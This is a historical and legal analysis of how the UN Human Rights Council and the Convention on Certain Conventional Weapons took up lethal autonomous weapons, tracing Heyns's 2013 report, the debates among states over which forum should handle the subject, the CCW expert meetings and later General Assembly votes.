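# The Human Rights Council and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as forums for lethal autonomous weapons, 2013–2016

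## The two forums, the two bodies of law and Heyns's 2013 report

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States first discussed such weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, a British weapons policy group. They met in the Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental human rights body, to hear Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law who reported to the Council on unlawful killings. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Heyns had asked for a halt to the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons until states agreed on a framework for them. Within six months, states had placed the subject in a second forum, the Convention on Certain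 Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons.

The two forums have different members and make decisions differently, and they tend to consider weapons under different bodies of law.

### The Council and the CCW

The General Assembly set up the Council in 2006. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council*, gives it 47 member states, which the Assembly elects by secret ballot, and allows it to make recommendations about human rights violations. Members serve three-year terms. Africa and the Asia-Pacific region hold 13 seats each, together more than half the total, while the Western group holds seven, according to OHCHR's *Human Rights Council* (2017), a guide from the UN human rights office. A text passes if a majority of members supports it, so no military power can block one alone, but the Council's decisions are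 not legally binding. States outside the Council, national human rights institutions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) take part in its sessions without a vote, and the human rights office supplies the secretariat. Members can pass resolutions, hold expert panels, commission studies and set up inquiries.

The CCW has no elected membership. It had 128 parties in March 2025, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) list *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The parties decide by consensus, which the UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026) describe in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* as the absence of any formal objection. A government can therefore let through a text it dislikes, but any single government can block one by objecting. Ebo and Prizeman credit the rule with bringing in a wide range of states, including the militarily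 significant ones, but say it has made substantive progress difficult.

Groups of governmental experts do much of the CCW's preparatory work. Outside organizations also attend. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded nearly 70 NGOs at the 1995 review conference, where the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also submitted reports and working papers. Unlike the Council's resolutions, a protocol produced by the CCW's parties is binding law for every state that accepts it.

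### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

The fourth CCW protocol, on lasers designed to blind, shows what the CCW can achieve. Sweden and Switzerland first tried to have the use of lasers against people declared illegal at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments knew nothing of the technology and took it for science fiction. She describes four expert meetings that the ICRC then held between 1989 and 1991 on the engineering, the injuries and the law, where opponents of regulation argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one.

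By January 1995, when government experts met to prepare the review conference, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed any protocol. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes that May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September the Department of Defense reversed its position. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. A few of the states most closely concerned had agreed on the central wording among themselves and presented it as the only version possible, though many governments would have preferred a stricter one.

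The protocol on blinding lasers came into force on 30 July 1998. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet deployed on the battlefield. The protocol bans the use and transfer of these lasers. States may still develop and stockpile them, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out, and nobody verifies compliance.

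Landmines were the main business of the same review conference, but the parties could not agree on comprehensive measures, and Canada took the subject outside the CCW. According to Ebo and Prizeman, the conference on a total ban that opened in Oslo in September 1997 worked from draft rules that allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus failed. The laser ban showed that the CCW could outlaw a weapon before anyone fought with it, but the parties agreed to that ban only after the one government still opposed changed its mind.

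### Humanitarian law and human rights law

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies only in armed conflict. It allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, but not to attack civilians or cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. International human rights law applies at all times and sets out what states owe to people. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits the arbitrary deprivation of life, and states may not suspend the right to life even in an emergency.

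In practice, a police officer must generally try lesser means before shooting to kill, but a soldier in battle need not. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor, applied this difference to drones in a May 2010 report, concluding that a targeted killing by drone outside armed conflict is almost never likely to be legal. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints the report.

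Human rights law and the law of war can both apply during armed conflict. Heyns insisted on this in 2013, writing that arbitrary killing is unlawful "in peacetime and in armed conflict". Lawyers commonly reconcile the two with the maxim *lex specialis*, under which the more specific rule governs when two rules cover the same matter. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, holding that the right to life continues in war but that the law of armed conflict determines whether a particular killing is arbitrary. If that is right, human rights law adds little to the question of whether a machine may fire on an enemy soldier, and a forum built on the law of war looks like the natural place to discuss it, though this reasoning applies only in armed conflict.

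The two institutions are less clearly divided than the two bodies of law. The Council has sent investigators to look into violations of humanitarian law as well as of human rights, so it already dealt with wartime conduct.

### Alston's proposal of 2010

Heyns wrote as the Council's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the Council appoints to investigate one subject, and they serve in a personal capacity. They visit countries, write to governments about alleged abuses and report at least once a year. They can recommend measures but cannot commit any state to them.

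Alston had raised autonomous weapons from the same post. In August 2010 he complained to the General Assembly that human rights bodies had left the subject to "an Asimov novel or Terminator film". *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston, 2010) described remote-controlled machine guns on Israel's border with Gaza and a South Korean sentry gun that, according to press accounts, could already fire on its own, though commanders still decided whether to fire. He doubted that human supervision would be much of a safeguard, citing research in which operators' performance fell by half on average when they controlled two unmanned aircraft.

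Alston asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian officials, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers. Its main task would be to find ways to make robotic weapons comply with both bodies of law, such as safety standards at least as good as those of comparable manned systems, testing before deployment, and recording devices that would let investigators reconstruct a killing. He did not propose a halt, and he put the question of whether to allow fully automated lethal force at all last, among those the group "could address".

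### What Heyns argued about war

Heyns called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" and adopted a definition used by both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch: robotic weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. He placed them at one end of a scale of human control. A drone has a person "in the loop" who decides to fire. A supervised system has a person "on the loop" who can override the machine, but Heyns thought the override might be of little use when the machine's decisions take nanoseconds, and he counted such a system as autonomous in effect. He also distinguished autonomous machines, which work in open and changing surroundings, from automatic ones such as household appliances.

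The boundary was hard to apply, and writers classified the same weapons differently. Heyns wrote that no state had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, and he listed the US Navy's Phalanx, which detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, among systems with some degree of autonomy. Anderson and Waxman, two American law professors writing in the same year, started from the Defense Department's definition and cited Phalanx as an autonomous weapon already in service. Heyns's report describes Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts radar transmitters, as "autonomous", while Alston's describes it as "semi-automated", with a human choosing the target.

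The legal analysis in Heyns's 2013 report has twelve paragraphs on the use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict and four on their use outside it. Outside armed conflict, he expected the weapons to have difficulty meeting the stricter requirements of human rights law.

Heyns began with the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. He wrote that existing sensors were inadequate and that a programmer would have to turn the law's loose description of a civilian into code. A robot would struggle to recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering. Distinction was even harder in insurgencies, where fighters wear no uniform and can be identified only by their behaviour. Yet Heyns did not assume that people do better. A frightened soldier facing a stranger may shoot at once, while a robot with no life to protect can move closer and fire only if fired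 upon.

Proportionality, which requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the anticipated military advantage before an attack, troubled Heyns more. The value of a target changes from one moment to the next, and the prevailing interpretations rely on ideas such as good faith, common sense and what a "reasonable military commander" would do. Heyns left open whether anyone could write these ideas into a program. He mentioned a proposal for commanders to judge proportionality and machines to do the rest.

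Heyns concluded that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet both rules, but one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. At the end of the report, he again allowed that autonomous weapons could foreseeably comply with humanitarian and human rights law in certain circumstances, especially if used alongside human soldiers. But he put the burden of proving this for each use on those who wanted to deploy them.

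Heyns also considered who could be held responsible for a crime committed by a robot, since the robot itself could not be. A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and did nothing, but he may not understand the software well enough to have known. Programmers and manufacturers might pay damages, but no single person is likely to understand how all the parts of such a machine interact, and the victims would often have to sue from abroad without money. If no one could be held responsible, Heyns wrote, users of the weapon would have impunity and the weapon itself should be considered unlawful.

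In the summary of his 2013 report, Heyns warned that lethal autonomous weapons might be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised". But the body of the report listed several systems that might work: naming a responsible person in advance, recording every lethal use and reviewing the footage afterwards, splitting liability among those involved, amending the rules on command, and relying more on state responsibility. He did not show that these would fail. On his evidence, the possible gap in accountability was a reason to delay deployment until states had closed it, but not enough to justify a permanent ban.

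Heyns took seriously the claim that robots could save lives. He wrote that they would not act from panic or revenge, that they do not rape, and that they might disarm people instead of killing them. He also recorded the view that states might have a duty to use such machines if they came to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He replied that the machines lack compassion and any grasp of what lies behind a person's actions, and that they might make wars more frequent. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers die, and if autonomous weapons removed that restraint, total deaths could rise even while each conflict killed fewer people. Neither side had data on this, and Heyns claimed only that the total "could" be higher. He added that where the public would not support sending troops, the alternative to a robot may be no force at all. Apart from the number of deaths,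 he objected that letting a machine decide to kill a person may be wrong in itself.

### What he asked the Council to do

Heyns made two requests of the Council. The first was to call on every state to declare its own moratorium on at least the "testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of autonomous weapons until there was an internationally agreed framework for them. The list omits research, and elsewhere in the report he described the value of free scientific study as a strong reason against regulating it. He also noted that military and civilian robots share much of their technology.

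The second was to invite the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a High Level Panel of experts from law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy, which would publish a report within a year. Heyns wanted the panel to take stock of the technology, judge whether existing law was adequate and propose a framework through which states could address the remaining issues. In his 30 May statement, reproduced in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013), he said the High Commissioner might convene the panel together with other UN bodies.

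Heyns asked the Council for a non-binding appeal and an expert study, both of which it could have approved by majority vote. He did not ask it to negotiate a treaty, and he did not say what form the framework should take. The options he surveyed ranged from outright bans to codes of conduct and exchanges of information.

### The objections of Anderson and Waxman

Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia answered Heyns within weeks in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a post on the American national security law site Lawfare. They thought he had presented the opposing case better than most advocates of a ban, and they agreed that the weapons needed regulation, but they strongly opposed giving the High Commissioner a leading role in it. They argued that the law of armed conflict already supplied robust standards, which would carry more weight with the states building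 the weapons than anything from the UN's human rights system. They preferred national regulation and international dialogue in which states would develop shared interpretations and practices.

Their second objection was to the moratorium. They argued that it would require a line between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons that fits how people and machines actually work together, and the disagreement over Phalanx suggests that they had a point. They also argued that the a moratorium would attract the states with the least invested in such weapons, while the most worrying actors would defect.

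Heyns had a partial answer to the complaint about who would join. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense had forbidden the development and fielding of autonomous weapons unless they went through set approval procedures, and he welcomed this as "a form of moratorium" by a major potential producer. It was weak because officials could exempt a weapon by approving it, but it showed that a heavily invested state might restrain itself.

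The objection to the High Commissioner's role is strongest for war, where military lawyers and commanders would have to apply any resulting rules. It also overstates the power of the panel Heyns proposed, which would have drafted a framework and left states to agree on it. Anderson and Waxman based their argument on the law of armed conflict, which does not govern a police force that arms a robot in peacetime.

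## The arguments over which forum should deal with autonomous weapons

### The Council debate of 30 May 2013

Several governments shared Anderson and Waxman's doubts about giving the subject to human rights bodies. When Heyns presented his report to the Council on 30 May 2013, he said that both the disarmament and the human rights bodies of the UN should be heard, according to a summary of the meeting by the UN's Geneva office.

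About two dozen states then commented on autonomous weapons, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that wants a ban. Her *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (2013) contains transcripts of what the delegates said aloud, which sometimes differed from their written texts. For example, Cuba's written statement did not mention a moratorium, but its delegate endorsed one.

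Nobody opposed further discussion, but many delegates wanted to hold it elsewhere. The European Union preferred the UN's arms control forums. It argued that humanitarian law governs the use of weapons, including those with no human in the loop, so the subject did not sit "squarely within the work of this council". The United Kingdom said that the Council should not deal with the subject. It also said that existing law was sufficient and that it would not support a ban. The United States welcomed more discussion but thought the implications went "beyond the Human Rights Council's core expertise". Austria found Heyns's proposed panel of experts interesting but did not consider the Council the right framework for it.

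Only France and Brazil named the CCW. France said that the CCW would bring together the necessary legal, technical and military skills, along with the states needed to make any rules universal. It questioned whether the High Commissioner for Human Rights needed to convene a panel. Brazil suggested discussing a future regime in the CCW, "without prejudice to the need for this Council to assess the issue", and supported the panel. A year later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Human rights concerns over killer robots* (2014) listed Switzerland, the UK and the US among the states that had called for the CCW. But none of the three named the CCW in the transcripts, and Switzerland backed Heyns's panel.

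Pakistan's delegate went further than Heyns, saying that national moratoria were not enough and asking states to consider a ban, with the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. Sierra Leone endorsed the moratorium and the panel. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a group of 56 states for which Pakistan also spoke, asked Heyns whether a moratorium would be enough and looked forward to more debate in the Council.

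A state's choice of forum was therefore a poor guide to how much regulation it wanted. Pakistan took its model for a ban from the CCW. Austria, which doubted that the Council was the right forum, later co-sponsored General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and proposed treaty negotiations.

Some delegates also asked about uses that the law of war does not cover. Sierra Leone asked whether sending a robot to kill a suspected terrorist outside a conflict zone would be an extrajudicial execution. Russia asked Heyns about "non-combat" uses. The EU, Britain and the United States did not address such cases in their statements.

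### The CCW mandate of November 2013

The CCW's parties took up the subject on 15 November 2013, less than six months after the Council debate. The chair was Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the disarmament ambassador of France, which had argued most explicitly for the CCW in May 2013. The parties asked the chair to convene a four-day informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in May 2014, to discuss questions about the emerging technology in light of the convention's purposes, and to report back.

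This mandate was for discussion and did not commit any government to negotiate, which probably made it easy for all of them to accept. Its wording also narrowed the subject. The word "lethal" left out weapons designed to stop people without killing them, and the convention's purposes directed the discussion towards war and away from policing.

In his next report to the Council, dated 1 April 2014, Heyns welcomed the decision as "an important and serious step forward". He noted that the UN's disarmament office and the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had also considered the weapons, and that the UN's disarmament research institute had begun an expert process. He praised the speed of these responses but did not want the Council to drop the subject.

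### The case for the CCW and Heyns's reply

In his reply in the 2014 report, Heyns agreed that autonomous weapons were "clearly among other things a disarmament issue", but said they were also a human rights issue because they could affect the rights to life and dignity. He wrote that states would be less likely to find a lasting and comprehensive solution if either forum dealt with the weapons alone, "with the one lacking the perspective of the other".

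The EU had argued that because humanitarian law governs weapons, the subject belonged in forums that deal with humanitarian law. Humanitarian law does govern weapons in war, but human rights law can apply to the same weapons, so the conclusion does not follow. Germany, which supported the EU's statement, called humanitarian law the *lex specialis* in armed conflict but said that states also had to observe human rights law "where applicable".

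Heyns noted that states had used drones beyond established armed conflicts, and he saw a danger that they would do the same with autonomous weapons. Elsewhere in the report, he wrote that some drone attacks may have taken place outside any armed conflict, and that those almost certainly did not meet the stricter requirements of human rights law. The comparison gives the Council good reason to consider autonomous weapons, but it is a weaker argument for having the Council judge their use on a battlefield, where humanitarian law supplies most of the detailed rules.

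Drones also made the British position awkward. They are weapons, and humanitarian law governs their use in war, so by the EU's argument the Council should not have discussed them either. Yet in May 2013 the British delegate distinguished drones from autonomous weapons "for the purposes of future discussion in this Council", apparently expecting the Council to keep discussing drones. By the time Heyns wrote his 2014 report, the Council had decided to hold an expert panel on drones.

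France had made a different legal argument, that the principle at stake in an arbitrary killing is the same whatever the weapon, so the Council had no particular reason to single out one kind. This has some merit, since a judge would ask whether a police killing was necessary and proportionate regardless of whether the police used a rifle or a robot. But France said in the same statement that the human role in the decision to open fire "must be preserved". If it matters whether a person makes that decision, the choice of weapon can matter too.

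The United States objected to the Council as a forum because it wanted technical, military and humanitarian law specialists in any discussion, and the Council's usual business requires few of them. Heyns had already tried to solve this problem in 2013 by proposing a panel that would include such specialists. Switzerland supported his proposal because it would bring experts from several fields together, so the Council's lack of expertise was a reason to convene the panel.

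In 2014 Heyns raised the reverse objection, that a disarmament forum would lack the human rights perspective. The warning was fair, but the CCW could likewise fill the gap by inviting human rights lawyers, so expertise alone does not settle which forum should lead.

The argument about participation was harder for Heyns to answer. The United States wanted a forum that included states already building autonomous functions into their weapons or considering it. It cited itself as an example, having for decades operated Aegis and Patriot missile defences, which can fire under human supervision without waiting for a person to choose each target. Rules would not restrict such states' weapons if those states refused to accept them. The Council could hear from these states, as it did in May 2013, but it could not bind them.

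Heyns accepted that states had to address the weapons "in that context", meaning disarmament. He had asked the Council for much more in 2013, when he called for a moratorium and a panel. His new recommendations on autonomous weapons dropped both calls and asked the Council only to "remain seized with" the subject, engage with the disarmament bodies' work and "make its voice heard". On drones, however, he asked the Council to set out its interpretation of the relevant law. He could have asked for the same on autonomous weapons, which would have given the members something definite to vote on.

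### The Council debate of June 2014

Heyns presented the new report on 12 June 2014, a month after the first CCW expert meeting. Thirty-two states spoke, but only nine speakers mentioned autonomous weapons, according to *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014) by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which belonged to the campaign for a ban. The drop from the previous year may be a poor measure of governments' interest, since most of the report was about national laws on police use of force.

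Brazil, Pakistan and the OIC agreed with Heyns that the Council should remain involved, and Cuba welcomed his attention to the subject. Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014) reported that Australia, the UK and the US wanted states to deal with autonomous weapons and other weapons issues in disarmament forums such as the CCW. China and Russia expressed interest but did not take a side. The CCW had by then begun its work, so the disagreement had shifted from where to start to whether the Council should continue alongside it.

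At a WILPF event the day before the debate, Heyns had argued more ambitiously that the Council could assess whether autonomous weapons were compatible with human rights, because preventing human rights violations is part of its mandate. In WILPF's account of his argument, other forums would then have to consider the Council's resolution and ban the weapons if they were incompatible. This overstates what a non-binding resolution can do, though a finding by the Council might have put pressure on governments at the CCW.

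The Council had an obvious opportunity to take a position that month, when Heyns's mandate was due for renewal. Sweden, which traditionally drafts the Council's resolutions on unlawful killings, had said in May 2013 that the 2014 text would include paragraphs "on the substance of the issue". Wareham took this as a promise to address the recommendations in Heyns's report. In the transcript, however, the Swedish delegate spoke about extrajudicial executions in general and did not mention autonomous weapons.

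On 26 June 2014 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 26/12, which renewed the mandate for three years. Reaching Critical Will and WILPF both saw the resolution as a basis for further work on autonomous weapons, but the only passage they quoted in support was a general request to keep examining situations "where early action might prevent further deterioration". The resolution probably contained no paragraph on the weapons themselves, since campaigners would have been unlikely to overlook one.

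### The CCW's record up to November 2026

France correctly predicted that the CCW would bring in the states whose participation mattered. Russia and the United States were still taking part in November 2026, but the parties had not agreed on any binding rules.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the parties to the Convention told a group of governmental experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". So ten years after the first mandate, the parties had still not decided whether they wanted a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group and drafted a text, which it revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states held that view.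 On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The review conference that November was supposed to start those talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a clear majority supported it early in the week. Løvold works with Lex International, which campaigns for such rules.

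Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates had to continue informally to get around its veto. The EU had asked in 2013 for arms control forums to handle the subject, but in this one a single government could exclude it.

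Løvold followed changes to the text through the final night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "including prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

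The parties accepted that version. They will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under humanitarian law, and the expert group will report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be viewed either positively or negatively. A protocol remains possible, but Russia, the United States or any other party can still block one.

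The consensus rule was only part of the reason for the failure. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats said that the US, the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. A majority vote would not have changed these governments' minds, and they could have stayed out of any treaty that the majority adopted. But the consensus rule let opponents stop the other parties from negotiating a protocol among themselves within the CCW. The UK had consistently seen no need for new rules since 2013, when it asked for a different forum but called existing law sufficient.

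The Council's advantage was that a majority of its members could have stated a common position while the CCW was still looking for consensus. The CCW's record does not show that the Council would have been better at making law, which Heyns had never asked it to do.

### Majority votes outside the CCW

The Council returned to military technology in October 2022, nine years after Heyns had proposed his panel. In resolution 51/22, it asked its Advisory Committee, a standing group of independent experts, to study the human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain. The subject was broader than autonomous weapons, and the Advisory Committee is a human rights body, not the mixed group Heyns had wanted. Still, the Council had commissioned a study of weapons technology while the CCW was working on the same field, as he had urged in 2014. The CCW's parties still gave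 their experts a new mandate in 2023.

The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, is a better test of what majority voting can achieve. On 1 November 2023 its First Committee approved, by 164 votes to five with eight abstentions, a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons and report on them. The *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Russia and India among the votes against, and China and Israel among the abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December with 152 votes in favour, and a second one a year later with 166, according to the online post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

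Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that the second resolution arranged talks in New York that were open to all states for the first time. Dozens of UN members have never joined the CCW, so the open talks addressed a weakness of the convention that the participation argument had left out.

The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. The Assembly returned the work to the CCW and asked its parties to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Most governments evidently still preferred a treaty that the military powers might join over one written without them.

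Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states voted for a further resolution in October 2026. The General Assembly's votes had shown from the start that a large majority of states wanted action, but the majority could not use those votes to overcome Russia's objection in Geneva a few weeks later.

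## Human rights law in the CCW expert meetings, 2014–2016

The parties to the CCW held three informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, before they created a formal group in December 2016. Heyns spoke at all three. Human rights law had no session of its own at the first meeting, and by the third it shared a morning with ethics. Most of the time set aside for legal questions went to humanitarian law throughout.

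### The meeting of May 2014

The three lawyers who opened the legal discussion on 14 May 2014 all thought that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal. One of them, Waxman, had answered Heyns on Lawfare a year earlier and now called a ban "not only unnecessary, but inappropriate" (Wareham, *Report on Activities*, 2014).

Heyns spoke the next day, in a second legal session, and said he was there in a personal capacity, not as special rapporteur. He urged delegates not to ignore human rights law, which applies at all times and complements humanitarian law. He thought it "equally important" for human rights bodies such as the Council to deal with the subject. He also relied on the Martens Clause, a passage in the treaties on the laws of war. Where no specific rule covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.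 Heyns said autonomous weapons were the "exact kind of situation" the clause was meant for.

At least seven governments brought up human rights during the week, most of them briefly. Egypt mentioned concerns under both humanitarian law and human rights law, and the Holy See said that compliance with both was "not optional". Germany and Sierra Leone invoked the right to life, and South Africa asked about the effect on human rights generally. Brazil said that work in the CCW should not stop the Council from acting. Mexico made the clearest legal argument, that states also had to consider human rights law because governments might use the weapons outside armed conflict.

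The United States disagreed, saying that humanitarian law was the relevant framework because it governs the legal reviews that states carry out before they adopt a new weapon. This reason was weak because the duty to hold such reviews comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which SIPRI describes as requiring states to check new weapons for compliance with international law, and international law includes human rights law.

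Yvette Stevens, the ambassador of Sierra Leone, chaired the session at which Heyns spoke. In her summary on the last day, she sided with him and said that states cannot set aside the value of human dignity.

### The meeting of April 2015

Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the 2015 meeting, put human rights on the agenda under "overarching issues". The session on the morning of 16 April covered the rights to life and dignity along with the main ethical questions. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, listed ethics and human rights among the topics the CCW had "rarely if ever considered" before.

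This time Heyns spoke on the basis of his UN work. He asked states to look at uses outside armed conflict and questioned whether the word "lethal" belonged in the CCW's name for the weapons. According to Article 36 (2015), he said that letting machines decide on the use of force was an affront to human dignity in both war and policing. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who spoke alongside him, also raised the right to a remedy, which victims could lose if nobody were responsible for what a machine had done.

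Ireland agreed that the subject went beyond humanitarian law and said that human rights forums needed to address it. Brazil asked what the Council's role should be. The American position had also changed since 2014. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) said that human rights law would play "a vital role" in discussions of law enforcement and of border or crowd control, but that humanitarian law "primarily" governed armed conflict. The United States thus conceded most of what Heyns had said about policing, and the two sides now disagreed mainly about war.

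Greece had asked the day before, in the session on humanitarian law, what the legal basis would be for prohibiting an autonomous weapon that could comply fully with that law. The only principle it could think of was the Martens Clause, and it doubted that the clause was enough to lead to new binding rules. The United States went further and denied that the clause prohibits any particular weapon.

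### The session of 14 April 2016

In 2016 Biontino set aside all of Wednesday for humanitarian law and Thursday morning for human rights and ethics. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016) lists four speakers for the Thursday session. Heyns, whose term was about to end, said that "autonomous weapons without meaningful human control should be banned", whereas in 2013 he had asked only for a moratorium.

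*Out from the shadows* (Acheson, 2016) reports several reasons Heyns gave. He argued that a person who has no control over a weapon cannot be held accountable for what it does, and he considered that lack of accountability a human rights violation in itself. He also gave a new reason to doubt that a human override would help much. People have become used to deferring to computers, and with so much at stake an operator might trust the machine even when there was time to stop it. He did not exempt machines that capture people instead of killing them, since capture is also a use of force.

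Eliav Lieblich, of the Radzyner Law School in Israel, based his argument on the duty to "exercise discretion". A state that attacks someone exercises power over that person, and the officials who use such power ought to judge each case individually. A pre-programmed weapon only carries out decisions that people made earlier, so the state uses its power without real discretion. If Lieblich was right, even a weapon that never hit the wrong person would be objectionable. The argument is most persuasive where officials already owe people individual judgment, as the police do. In battle, soldiers may treat membership of the enemy's armed forces as reason enough to attack, and a programmer can write that rule in advance. Lieblich and Heyns both worried about what would happen if a government used a weapon programmed for war to enforce the law.

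The other two speakers were Danièle Bourcier, who discussed programming machines to make judge-like decisions, and Pablo Kalmanovitz of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. Kalmanovitz warned that militarily advanced states might program their weapons to protect their own soldiers at the expense of civilians. Greater harm to civilians could then come to seem proportionate.

Fifteen states took part in the discussion. Chile endorsed a ban on the spot and told campaigners to "put us on the list". Costa Rica said machines should not decide whether people live or die, because machines are amoral and do not die. Norway asked Heyns how autonomous weapons might develop in law enforcement. The United States repeated its commitment to human rights but argued that ethical conduct would depend "less on the inherent nature of a technology" than on how people used it. According to Wareham, nobody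 said human rights law was out of place. But Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey had said earlier in the week that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, which would leave human rights law with little to add in war.

### Heyns's dignity argument

Others had argued before Heyns that a killing can be wrong because of who or what decides on it. The ICRC's report on the expert meeting it held in March 2014 recorded the view that the way soldiers kill matters, even when they attack a lawful target (ICRC, 2014). Heyns (2017) turned this view into a legal argument in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. He thought most writers asked only whether machines could follow the rules on targeting. He also asked whether machines should have power over life and death at all, even if they hit only lawful targets.

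The argument begins with the ban on arbitrary killing. Heyns drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that lethal force is lawful only if a person has deliberated about using it. On this view, people have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they cannot delegate such authority to a machine. Heyns required someone to consider the attack, conclude that force was necessary and take responsibility for that conclusion, but he did not require a person to approve every shot.

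A machine cannot deliberate in this sense or bear responsibility. It does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one. It is not a moral agent, and Heyns thought it obviously futile to fine or jail a robot.

Heyns argued that programmers and commanders do not provide the necessary deliberation, because they decide in advance and cannot know the full circumstances in which a fully autonomous weapon will fire. He compared this to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature rules beforehand that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. Lawyers widely regard such laws as a violation of the right to life, because no judge can decide that a particular defendant should live. Heyns concluded that a killing is arbitrary if nobody has deliberated about it, even when the target is lawful.

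Heyns used dignity to explain why deliberation matters. He argued that dignity requires others to treat each person as a separate and irreplaceable individual, and that people keep this right in war even after they lose their protection against attack. On this view, a machine that kills by calculation treats its target as an object to destroy and removes any chance of mercy. When a soldier kills lawfully today, the law must permit the killing and the soldier must also think it warranted. Heyns gave the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety in December 1943 when he could have shot it down.

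Suppose a machine more accurate than any soldier finds and kills an enemy combatant who is armed, unhurt and not surrendering, and harms nobody else. Heyns's doubts about sensors and proportionality would not apply, but he would still say that the killing violated the combatant's rights to life and dignity if nobody had meaningful control over the machine.

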